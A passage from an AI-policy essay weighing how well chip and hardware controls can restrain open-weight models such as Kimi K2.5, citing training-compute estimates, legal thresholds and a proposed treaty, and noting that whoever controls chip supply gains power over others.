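Developers of open models need less hardware than this plan might suggest. Epoch estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5's total is below the thresholds in the California and European laws but above the limit in the proposed treaty against superintelligence. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold two copies of GLM-5.3's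 weights. Even the treaty's inspectors wouldn't monitor a machine that small, so someone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it legally.

Supporters can reply that hardware controls are meant for the next generation of models and can't recall the last one. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies an attacker can run at once, which matters if the danger comes from large groups of agents. But the controls become less effective as developers find more efficient methods, and may encourage developers to look for those methods. If the controls delay an outsider by a year, defenders need to use that year to finish their repairs.

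Whoever controls the supply of chips also gains power over everyone who needs them. A government that denies chips to reckless developers could later deny them to a rival's hospitals or to its own critics. Limiting the controls to the largest clusters would leave ordinary users alone, and requiring several governments to approve each refusal would make abuse harder. Plan A, in which the United States and China control the supply together, gives each some protection against the other, but the rest of the world would have to trust them both.
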